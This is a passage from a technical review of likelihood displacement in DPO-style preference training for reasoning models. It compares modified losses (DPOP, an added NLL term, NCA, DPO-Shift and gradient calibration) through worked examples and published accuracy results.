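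Displacement can become much more damaging when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct responses became less likely while the reward kept rising. Then the likelihood of correct responses dropped sharply and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct response, so GRPO was penalizing many good searches. Adding a penalty for falling likelihood stabilized training and improved the 7B model's results by a relative 37 percent.

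The model's predictions became more spread out before this collapse, whereas Ren and Sutherland saw them become more concentrated under DPO. The two failures may therefore have the same cause but develop differently.

### Applying the account to DPO on reasoning

GRPO samples new solutions from the current model throughout training, while offline DPO reuses the same pairs, so the strength of the effect could differ. The GRPO studies support the mechanism, but they don't show that filtering reasoning pairs by CHES would make DPO more accurate.

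Such a filter might also discard useful pairs. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared superficial edits to GSM8K solutions with edits that changed the final answer or an arithmetic operation. The superficial edits moved a solution's vector further in a standard text-embedding model. If hidden embeddings behave similarly, a correct solution and a wrong one that differ only in the decisive step would have very similar embeddings, and the filter might drop the pair that best isolates the error.

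Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes the same argument. The argument leaves out benign shifts towards other correct derivations.

Reducing displacement does not guarantee better reasoning either. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes a loss called SquaredPO, which reduced the likelihood of chosen answers less than DPO did. SquaredPO did slightly better than DPO on coding but worse on science and mathematics (STEM) tasks.

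## Losses that keep the correct solution likely

Developers can also counter likelihood displacement by changing the loss. DPO always gives equal weight to raising the correct solution's likelihood and lowering the wrong one's. Most modified losses give more weight to the correct solution, but they differ in when the extra weight applies and whether it ever stops.

### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in 2024 as a remedy for pairs with small edit distances. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen solution is less likely than under the reference model. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the group that analyzed gradient entanglement, the loss is

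$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) writes the same loss with an extra factor of $\beta$ in the penalty, so when $\beta$ is 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 5 in that paper is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 0.5 here.

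When the chosen solution is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO. Below that level, the penalty grows in proportion to the lost log-likelihood. In the first worked example, the correct solution lost 15 units of log-likelihood and the wrong one lost 33, which gave a margin of 1.8 and a DPO loss of 0.153. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, DPOP subtracts 7.5 from that margin and the loss rises to 5.7, far above its starting value of 0.693. If the correct solution had instead gained 3 units and the wrong one had lost 15, the loss would be 0.153 under both methods.

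Let $m'$ be the margin after the penalty. While the penalty is active, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\sigma(-m')\,\big[(\beta + \lambda)\, g_c - \beta\, g_r\big]$$

The penalty multiplies the chosen solution's weight by $1 + \lambda/\beta$, which is 6 here, and leaves the rejected solution's weight at $\beta$. The correct solution becomes more likely as long as the inner product of the two gradients is below $(1 + \lambda/\beta)\|g_c\|^2$, whereas DPO requires it to be below $\|g_c\|^2$. The shared factor $\sigma(-m')$ grows from 0.14 to nearly 1 in the worked example, so the push on the wrong solution becomes stronger too.

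More weight on the correct solution makes it harder to lower the wrong one. Take the earlier pair of gradients with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. If $k$ is the ratio of the chosen solution's weight to the rejected one's, the two log-likelihoods change in proportion to

$$4k - 5 \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad 5k - 9 \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

In DPO, $k$ is 1, so the correct solution changes by −1 and the wrong one by −4. The correct solution rises once $k$ exceeds 1.25, and the wrong one falls only while $k$ is below 1.8. When $k$ is 6, the correct solution rises by 19 and the wrong one by 21, so the gap between them shrinks, which can't happen when DPO takes a small step on a single pair.

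But this phase is short, because the penalty switches off once the correct solution returns to its reference likelihood. With very small steps and fixed gradients, the penalty would be active for about one step in twenty. The correct solution would stay near the reference level while the wrong one fell by 2.75 per step on average, compared with 4 under DPO. The penalty never lifts the correct solution above that level.

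In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with Mistral 7B and Reddit summaries, DPO usually made the chosen summaries less likely, while DPOP and three other losses that add a term for the chosen answer made them more likely.

*Rethinking DPO* correctly objects that DPOP still has the same kind of optimum as DPO, in which the wrong solution has zero probability and the correct one may have any probability above zero. A large enough drop in the wrong solution's likelihood can offset any finite penalty, although with the settings above, the wrong solution must drop by six units to offset a one-unit drop in the correct one.

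The paper also argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. This matters less than it seems for long solutions, because their probabilities are always close to zero and the penalty depends on the log-likelihood. A drop in log-likelihood of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens already adds a penalty of 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Hu and colleagues note a practical drawback in that developers have another setting to tune. The abbreviation "DPOP" is ambiguous. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which keeps the ordinary pairwise loss and adds a penalty on a third, generated response.

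### Adding an NLL term

A more direct remedy is to add ordinary SFT on the chosen solution to the DPO loss. The version that Pang and colleagues used divides this NLL term by the number of tokens in the solution, $|y_c|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The DPOP penalty sits inside the sigmoid, so its pull fades with the rest of the gradient once the adjusted margin is large. The NLL term sits outside it. The weights on the two solutions' gradients are

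$$\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad \beta\,\sigma(-m) \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

As the margin grows, the push on the wrong solution dies away while the extra pull on the correct one keeps its weight. It weakens only when the model predicts the correct solution's tokens with near certainty, since their gradients are then small. For a 100-token solution with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights are:

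| Margin | Weight on the correct solution | Weight on the wrong solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 6.6 |

With the gradients from the example above, the correct solution would become slightly less likely at first, because the starting ratio of 1.2 is just below the required 1.25. Its likelihood would start to rise at a margin of about 0.4, and beyond a margin of about 1.9, the wrong solution's likelihood would rise too. The term protects longer solutions less per token, because its weight shrinks with length. At 400 tokens, the ratio starts at only 1.05.

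#### The experiment by Pang and colleagues

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-chat and tested the term on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They built the MATH and ARC pairs much as they had built the GSM8K pairs, with about 75,000 for MATH and 20,000 for ARC in the first round. ARC provides no written reasoning, so the model wrote all the chosen solutions for it, and some probably reached the right option by luck. In each later round, they sampled new pairs from the latest model and used that model as the reference.

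| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO with the NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

After one round, adding the NLL term to DPO had raised accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC. On the mathematics problems, SFT followed by DPO left the model less accurate than DPO alone. DPO with the NLL term reached 73.1 percent on GSM8K whether or not SFT came first. The model therefore benefited from the NLL term raising the likelihood of correct solutions during preference training, and not simply from having seen those solutions.

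How much the wrong solutions helped varied by task. On GSM8K, the combined loss beat SFT by 7.9 points. On MATH, it beat SFT by only 0.9 points, not much more than the sampling error on 5,000 test problems, so nearly all of the gain there could have come from imitating correct solutions. On ARC, by contrast, plain DPO beat SFT by three points.

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially after SFT, but more likely when the NLL term was added. On MATH and ARC, their likelihood barely rose under DPO but rose noticeably with the term. DPO thus failed on MATH even though the chosen solutions did not clearly become less likely.

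On GSM8K, SFT on only the chosen solutions also made the rejected ones more likely, until the two were almost equally likely. The combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely, which Pang and colleagues suggest is why it beat SFT.

The gain on GSM8K seems to be more than a reduction in random errors. Before training, the model scored 55.6 percent with a single attempt and 70.7 percent with a majority vote over 32 attempts. One round with the NLL term raised single-attempt accuracy to 73.1 percent, above the earlier voting score. After three rounds, voting still raised accuracy from 81.1 to 88.2 percent. A fourth round added only 0.5 points to single-attempt accuracy.

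Pang and colleagues attribute the gains from later rounds to updating the model each round, not just to having more pairs. One round on twice as many pairs reached 74.8 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for two rounds. But they ran plain DPO for only one round, so the later results are not evidence for the NLL term.

Pang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from four values while training with the combined loss and described only one search over $\beta$, so plain DPO might have done better at other settings. They also caution that the model itself generated most of their pairs, so both solutions in a pair were already fairly likely. They do not know whether the added term is necessary for solutions from other models.

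### Absolute rewards

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), the loss that did better than DPO on UltraInteract, fixes the level of each reward instead of adding a term to the margin. Chen and colleagues derive it from the problem of guessing whether a solution came from the reference model or from the ideal model under the RLHF objective. The correct odds depend on how much more likely the solution is under the ideal model, and therefore include the constant $Z(x)$, which cancels when DPO compares two solutions. NCA makes the reward absorb this constant, so the reward can no longer shift freely up or down.

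In theory, the best solution to a problem then never has a negative reward, which DPO doesn't guarantee. The best solution's ideal reward is the log of its $e^{r/\beta}$ minus the log of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's solutions, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

For one pair, the NCA loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_r)$$

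where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected solutions. The first term raises the chosen reward, the second lowers it, and the third lowers the rejected reward. The resulting weights are

$$\beta\left[\sigma(-\hat r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\hat r_c)\right] \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma(\hat r_r) \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

Both weights start at $\beta/4$, so the first NCA step points in the same direction as a DPO step and can make the correct solution less likely. The two methods diverge once the rewards have moved. At the rewards in the first worked example, −1.5 for the correct solution and −3.3 for the wrong one, DPO would still give equal weight to pushing the correct solution up and the wrong one down. NCA would give about 41 times as much weight to pushing the correct one up.

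The decline also has a limit. Lowering the wrong solution's reward can reduce the NCA loss by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, or about 0.35. So if the average loss is below its starting value, the average chosen reward must be above about −0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the correct solutions can't have lost more than about 8.5 units of log-likelihood on average, though individual solutions can lose more.

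NCA also limits how much the likelihood rises. The first two terms balance at a chosen reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69, and above that level NCA makes the solution less likely again. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is a gain of about 7 units of log-likelihood. NCA can prevent a collapse in likelihood, but it does not imitate correct solutions as closely as SFT does. This may be one reason its 7B model stayed so far below a comparable SFT model on UltraInteract.

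Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good solutions are rare and the model should stay close to them. They think DPO may suit tasks such as summarization and role-playing, where the labels only record which answer is better. Their chat results fit this advice. With two UltraFeedback answers per prompt, NCA scored 73.2 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, while its counterpart based on relative rewards scored 73.8.

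### Less weight on the rejected solution

A developer can also change the ratio of the weights by weakening the push on the wrong solution. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_c - f\, \hat r_r\big)$$

The ratio of the weights is $1/f$ at every step. In the running example, an $f$ between about 0.56 and 0.8 would raise the probability of the correct solution and lower that of the wrong one.

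Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's log-likelihood after a single step differs from its value after a DPO step by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. The chosen answer ends up more likely than it would with DPO if the inner product is positive, but its margin over the rejected answer is smaller if the inner product is below $\|g_r\|^2$. For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the first condition held for 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback's test pairs and the second for 81.7 percent. For most pairs, then, a lower $f$ keeps the chosen answer more likely but separates it less from the rejected one.

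Small changes in $f$ had large effects. When $f$ was 1.05, which gives the rejected answer slightly more weight than the chosen one, the model soon produced unreadable text. When $f$ was 0.95, its perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about 0.22, compared with 0.05 for DPO.

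The more likely answers did not always make for a better model. MT-Bench scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The Llama model with an $f$ of 0.95 scored slightly below DPO despite its much lower perplexity. At an $f$ of 0.5, both models lost part of DPO's gain over SFT. Yang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the chosen answers and learning less from their contrast with the rejected ones. They also tried changing $f$ during training, and gradually raising it from 0.95 to 1 gave the best Qwen score, 7.04.

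### Normalized gradients and the disentanglement band

A fixed ratio suits only some pairs, because the right value depends on the two gradients. Yuan and colleagues propose normalizing the gradients, which sets the ratio to $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, the correct solution then gains $\|g_c\|(1-\rho)$ and the wrong one loses $\|g_r\|(1-\rho)$, up to a common factor. Both changes have the right sign whenever $\rho$ is below 1, but they are tiny when $\rho$ is close to 1, so very similar solutions separate slowly. Yuan and colleagues did not report accuracy tests for this proposal.

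Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turned the same idea into a test for many losses. They start from what they call an incentive-score decomposition. "Score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-likelihood, and the incentives are the weights on the two scores. Any loss that depends only on the two solutions' log-likelihoods produces an update of the form

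$$w_c\, g_c - w_r\, g_r$$

The model and the data determine the two gradients, and the loss determines the two weights. For a positive cosine $\rho$, a small step preserves or raises the correct solution and doesn't raise the wrong one if

$$\rho\, \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{w_c}{w_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

This range is the disentanglement band. Both solutions become less likely below it and more likely above it. In the running example, $\rho$ is 0.83 and the ratio of the lengths is 1.5, so the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar.

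The midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale is $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the ratio that normalized gradients produce. Chen, Wu and colleagues recommend this point because it leaves the most room for fluctuations in either direction.

In their training runs, DPO and IPO often made both answers less likely. CPO, whose NLL term is not divided by length, had a wide band but often reached or passed its upper edge, so both answers became more likely. The BCE loss that Lin and Han used on corrected mathematics solutions stayed near the middle. Separate terms for the two answers did not always help, since the DDRO loss has them and still left the band with Pythia 2.8B.

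Length normalization can also change the ratio. Under SimPO, the ratio is the length of the rejected solution divided by that of the chosen one, so it is 2 if the rejected solution is twice as long. Yuan and colleagues point out that this tends to move the ratio in the right direction, because a longer solution often has a larger gradient.

#### Reward calibration

Chen, Wu and colleagues use the band in a method called reward calibration, which works with most existing losses. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged but rescales the two gradients so that their weights have the target ratio. For DPO in the running example, it multiplies the correct solution's gradient by 1.22 and the wrong one's by 0.82. The correct solution's log-likelihood then rises by 0.82 instead of falling by 1, and the wrong one's falls by 1.22 instead of 4.

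Measuring full gradients for every solution would take a lot of compute, so the method uses only the output layer or the last adapter layers. It also smooths the estimates over many training steps. The method lengthens an 11-hour Mistral-7B run to about 11.4 hours. Because of the smoothing, it corrects the typical ratio, and an unusual pair can still fall outside its own band. Like the entanglement formulas, the band leaves out the effects of other pairs.

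The accuracy results are less impressive than the likelihood curves. These models trained on UltraFeedback's chat pairs, not on correct and wrong solutions.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GSM8K, calibrated | MATH | MATH, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 37.6 | 38.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 36.4 | 37.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BCE | 37.8 | 37.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 34.7 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
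| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 36.2 | 35.4 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BCE | 35.4 | 35.6 | 24.0 | 24.2 |

Across all seven losses and both models, calibration changed GSM8K accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.7 points, except in one Mistral run with DDRO that had scored zero without it. The scores have standard errors of about 1.3 points, so none of the changes in that range is convincing. The Qwen scores are also surprisingly low, given that the older Qwen2-7B-SFT solved 88 percent of the problems before DPO. They may greatly understate the model's ability because of how its answers are formatted.

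Calibration appears to have a much larger effect on Mistral-7B's average over six benchmarks, which rose from 24.3 to 36.4 percent when calibration was added to DPO. But without calibration, the DPO model's scores on three benchmarks matched those of the failed DDRO model to two decimal places, and it was near chance on multiple-choice questions. Yet it solved 37.6 percent of GSM8K problems, while the DDRO model solved none. An evaluation or reporting error could explain these scores better than a loss of reasoning ability.

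### Guarantees, costs and accuracy

The first worked example shows how much each loss penalizes a joint decline. The table compares that decline with the outcome in which the correct solution gains 3 units and the wrong one loses 15. The example assumes 100 tokens in the correct solution, $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ for DPOP, $\alpha = 1$ for the NLL term and $f = 0.8$ for DPO-Shift.

| Loss | Before training | Correct −15, wrong −33 | Correct +3, wrong −15 |
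|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DPOP | 0.69 | 5.70 | 0.15 |
| DPO with NLL term | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| NCA | 1.39 | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

All four modified losses are lower for the second outcome, but only DPOP and NCA are higher for the joint decline than for no training. The length-normalized NLL term adds only 0.15 to the loss when the correct solution's log-probability falls by 15 units. It pushes that probability up at every training step but doesn't rule out a decline.

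Normalized gradients and reward calibration are missing from the table because they change the update and not the value of the loss. The methods' main protections and costs are:

| Method | Protection for the correct solution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Strong pull back to the reference likelihood, but none above it | Another setting to tune, and wrong solutions may rise while the penalty is active |
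| NLL term | A pull that continues after the margin is large | Wrong solutions may rise late in training, and long solutions get a weaker pull |
| NCA | A limit on the average decline | Stops raising a correct solution at a fixed reward |
| DPO-Shift | A constant advantage in weight, with no limit on the decline | A smaller margin between correct and wrong solutions |
| Normalized gradients | No decline from a small step on the solution's own pair | Extra gradient measurements, and slow separation of similar solutions |

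The losses that most strongly protect the correct solution's likelihood don't have the strongest evidence of improving accuracy. The NLL term gives some of the weakest protection, yet it has the clearest gain over DPO on pairs of correct and wrong mathematics solutions. NCA also clearly beat DPO on UltraInteract, but those pairs came from models other than the one being trained. The two experiments used different models and data, so they can't show whether the NLL term or NCA is better. The tests of DPOP and DPO-Shift described here measured likelihood and chat quality, not mathematical accuracy.

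The evidence on the NLL term is mixed for models trained on chat data. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, CPO scored 8 to 18 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. In the uncalibrated runs by Chen, Wu and colleagues, CPO scored 1.2 points lower than DPO with Mistral-7B and 1.5 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B.

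## Whether falling likelihood explains the lost accuracy

Most of the modified losses are based on the claim that DPO lowers accuracy by making correct solutions less likely. But likelihood curves show only the likelihood of solutions in the training data, while accuracy depends on every solution that reaches the right answer.

### One solution and all correct solutions

Suppose a problem has only five possible solutions, three of them correct. The table gives their probabilities before training and after two imaginary DPO runs.

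| Solution | Before | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, chosen in training | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correct, not in the data | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correct, not in the data | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, rejected in training | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, not in the data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In run A, the chosen solution loses half its probability, but accuracy rises from 40 to 70 percent because the other correct solutions gain probability. In run B, the chosen solution becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but accuracy falls to 30 percent because a wrong solution outside the pair gains probability. The DPO loss is still lower for run B because its margin is larger, at 0.17 compared with 0.13 for run A when $\beta$ is 0.1.

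Real solutions are far less likely than these, so the likelihood of a single one matters only as a sign of whether other correct solutions have become more or less likely. *Rethinking DPO* reports experiments in which both answers in a pair became less likely and probability moved to responses outside the training data. In mathematics, nearly all correct solutions are also outside the training data, so some of that probability could go to them.

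The link between likelihood and accuracy is weaker when a benchmark uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the solution becomes less likely but the greedy output stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the likelihood but can change the answer.

### The case for a causal link

Models trained with losses that keep the chosen solutions likely tend to be more accurate. Pang and colleagues' NLL term raised both the likelihood of the chosen solutions and accuracy on GSM8K. Among the three losses that Yuan and colleagues tried on UltraInteract, DPO had the lowest chosen reward and the lowest accuracy.

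The NLL term also seems to do little when there is no decline in likelihood to prevent. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to DPO on mathematics problems, using pairs sampled from the current model or a recent copy of it, and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the chosen solutions not having become much less likely in the first place.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar on chat data. They combined three values of $\beta$ with four weights on the NLL term, and in the runs where the term barely affected likelihood, it also barely affected performance. This is only mild support, because a term too weak to change the likelihoods may be too weak to change anything else.

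Declines in likelihood can also persist. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracked the likelihood of each chosen answer over four passes through the data. Of the answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 percent became less likely still in every later pass. In Razin and colleagues' runs on one-word answers, by contrast, the chosen word's likelihood often recovered.

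Factual questions provide some of the best support for this explanation. Shi and colleagues tested their models on trivia-style questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the models that gave higher likelihood to held-out preferred answers scored better. Like mathematics problems, these questions have few right answers. But a name or a date can be worded in only a few ways, so the probability of one written answer is close to the probability of being right. This need not be true of a derivation, which can be worded in many more ways.

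### What else the modified losses change

A high learning rate can lower both likelihood and accuracy without one causing the other. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The same loss improved reasoning at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷, with pairs sampled from the model itself. So a change to the loss that limits how far the model moves could protect both accuracy and likelihood.

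Several of the proposed losses limit movement. SquaredPO, the loss from the study with four passes, has an effective $\beta$ that rises when a chosen answer becomes less likely, which pulls the answer's probability back towards its reference value. Under this loss, only 4.21 percent of the chosen answers whose likelihood fell in the first pass kept becoming less likely. Since the loss changes regularization to change likelihood, a difference in accuracy could come from either change.

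The NLL term changes the effective learning rate because it keeps pushing up the likelihood of the correct solution after the margin has grown. Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which partly compensates for this by dividing each update by a running measure of recent gradient size.

Adam's compensation for small gradients can also destabilize training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that this happened less often when they increased epsilon, a small constant added to the denominator in Adam's update. They suggest that when epsilon is too small, Adam keeps taking steps of nearly constant size after the gradient has almost vanished, which makes the updates noisy. An NLL term keeps the gradient from vanishing and might stabilize training for that reason alone.

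The term is also ordinary SFT, so a model may gain from imitating correct solutions whether or not DPO had made them less likely. Pang and colleagues' model probably gained this way on MATH. If the term is divided by solution length, it can also favor shorter solutions, as Lanchantin and colleagues observed.

### A higher likelihood and a lower accuracy

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct counterevidence in mathematics. Their models solve problems over several turns, writing Python code and reading the interpreter's output before giving an answer. Their version of DPO excludes that output from the loss because the model did not generate it.

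They fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B on 510,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems, then ran three rounds of DPO, each on a different third of 60,000 prompts. For each prompt they sampled 30 solutions, 20 from the newest model and 10 from the one before it, and paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. After each round, the newest model became the reference. They also repeated the NLL comparison on a model that had received only 100 steps of SFT, enough to learn to use Python.

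| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Full SFT, then three rounds of DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| The same with an NLL term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| 100 steps of SFT, then one round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| The same with an NLL term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The NLL term improved the undertrained model's accuracy but reduced the well-trained model's. At step 200 of the third round, the well-trained model's chosen solutions had an average log-likelihood of −126 with the term and −166 without it, while its rejected solutions averaged −222 and −350, respectively. The version trained without the term was more accurate even though it gave the chosen solutions a lower likelihood. It also separated chosen from rejected solutions by almost twice as much, 184 units compared with 96.

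The losses of 2.2 and 1.7 points are each about one and a half times the sampling error of the comparison, so neither is conclusive alone. Both runs also ended with accuracy well above the SFT model's. The result rules out a simple rule that higher likelihood means higher accuracy, but it does not show that the NLL term generally harms well-trained models.

#### Loss of variety

Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a collapse of the model's distribution, meaning that its solutions become too alike. Each round draws new pairs from the model's own samples, so if the model generates the same few solutions, it learns less from the next round.

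The timing is consistent with this. With the NLL term, the best model came from the second round, whereas plain DPO kept improving. After two rounds, plain DPO had reached 82.5 percent on GSM8K and 49.7 percent on MATH, so much of its final lead came from the third round.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Xiong and colleagues made two changes that they expected to reduce variety, and both lowered final accuracy. Drawing all 30 solutions from the newest model gave 83.1 percent on GSM8K and 49.5 percent on MATH. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 produced a larger gain in the first round, but the final scores were 81.7 and 50.1 percent.

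This explanation also affects how to interpret the log-likelihoods. By the third round, each run was training mostly on solutions written by its own models. A model that has narrowed to a few wordings assigns a high likelihood to its own samples, even if it is no better at mathematics. The figures of −126 and −166 also describe different sets of solutions, so part of the gap may come from the samples rather than from a difference in the likelihoods the two models would assign to the same text.

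More concentrated predictions do not always reduce accuracy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs with regularly refreshed samples, the model's next-token predictions became much less spread out, but accuracy rose well above its starting level. The loss of variety may matter mainly when it leaves too few useful preference pairs for later training rounds.

#### Why the term helped other models

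Xiong and colleagues suggest that the NLL term helped because Pang and colleagues' Llama-2 chat model had not been fine-tuned on the task. That can't be the full explanation, because the term helped on GSM8K even when the model first went through SFT on the chosen solutions. But the model may have remained undertrained after SFT, since it still failed on about a third of GSM8K problems.

Pan and colleagues' 7B reasoning model fits this account less well, because it was already strong before training and the NLL term still helped. But they favored short solutions, trained on a fixed set of pairs and used a much higher learning rate than Xiong and colleagues. An NLL term may help more when plain DPO would damage the model than when plain DPO already works.

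### Better chat models with less likely answers

Performance can also improve while both likelihoods fall. Shen and colleagues found this while developing AIPO, a method that repeatedly generates new chat pairs from the latest model. The first part of the method, $\alpha$-DPO, changes the margin that each pair has to reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta\, s_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

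With a positive $\alpha$, the loss requires a larger margin when the reference model favors the chosen answer and a smaller one when it favors the rejected answer. Shen and colleagues wanted unreliable labels for pairs of similar answers to have less effect.

Under $\alpha$-DPO, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, but the model's scores on chat benchmarks rose. Shen and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the model was moving away from its old answers. Those answers had little room to become more likely. In an analysis of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the typical token probability was 0.76 (an average log-probability of −0.27 per token) for the model's own chosen answers and 0.32 for UltraFeedback's chosen answers, which other models wrote.

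Adding an NLL term, the final component of AIPO, largely stopped the decline in likelihood and improved scores among answers of similar length. Adding the same term to plain DPO had only a marginal effect on performance. So the model improved even while the likelihood fell, but it improved more when the likelihood stayed mostly stable.

Shi and colleagues looked directly for the best level of likelihood. They trained 7B and 35B Cohere models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six settings of each method. During training, they measured the likelihood of preferred answers in a held-out set and used a reward model to compare the trained model's output with that of other chatbots.

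The best models usually had likelihoods in the middle of the range. When Shi and colleagues plotted performance against likelihood, a curve with one bend fitted the points better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error for both model sizes. Models with lower likelihood wrote more varied answers, which seemed to improve performance up to a point and then reduce it.

For DPO and IPO, the turning point often coincided with a change in how probability was distributed among the model's ten most likely next tokens. At first, it spread more evenly as the model gave more probability to alternatives to the wording in the data. Later it concentrated again, apparently on tokens that the preferred answers did not contain, and performance declined. This later phase resembles the squeezing effect, and it suggests that where the lost probability goes is a better warning sign than how much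 is lost.

These results may transfer poorly to mathematics. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a DPO step should raise an answer's likelihood if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies. A mediocre chat answer can win one comparison even though the model overrates it, and its likelihood should then fall. But a correct solution beats a wrong one 100 percent of the time, so the model cannot overestimate its chance of winning, and this particular reason for a harmless decline does not apply.

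### Removing one side of the update

If DPO did harm only by making chosen answers less likely, removing the push against rejected answers should help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on chat data in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (later retitled *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*). They split each DPO update into a push up on the chosen answer and a push down on the rejected one, then checked whether each would make the finished model's answers more likely.

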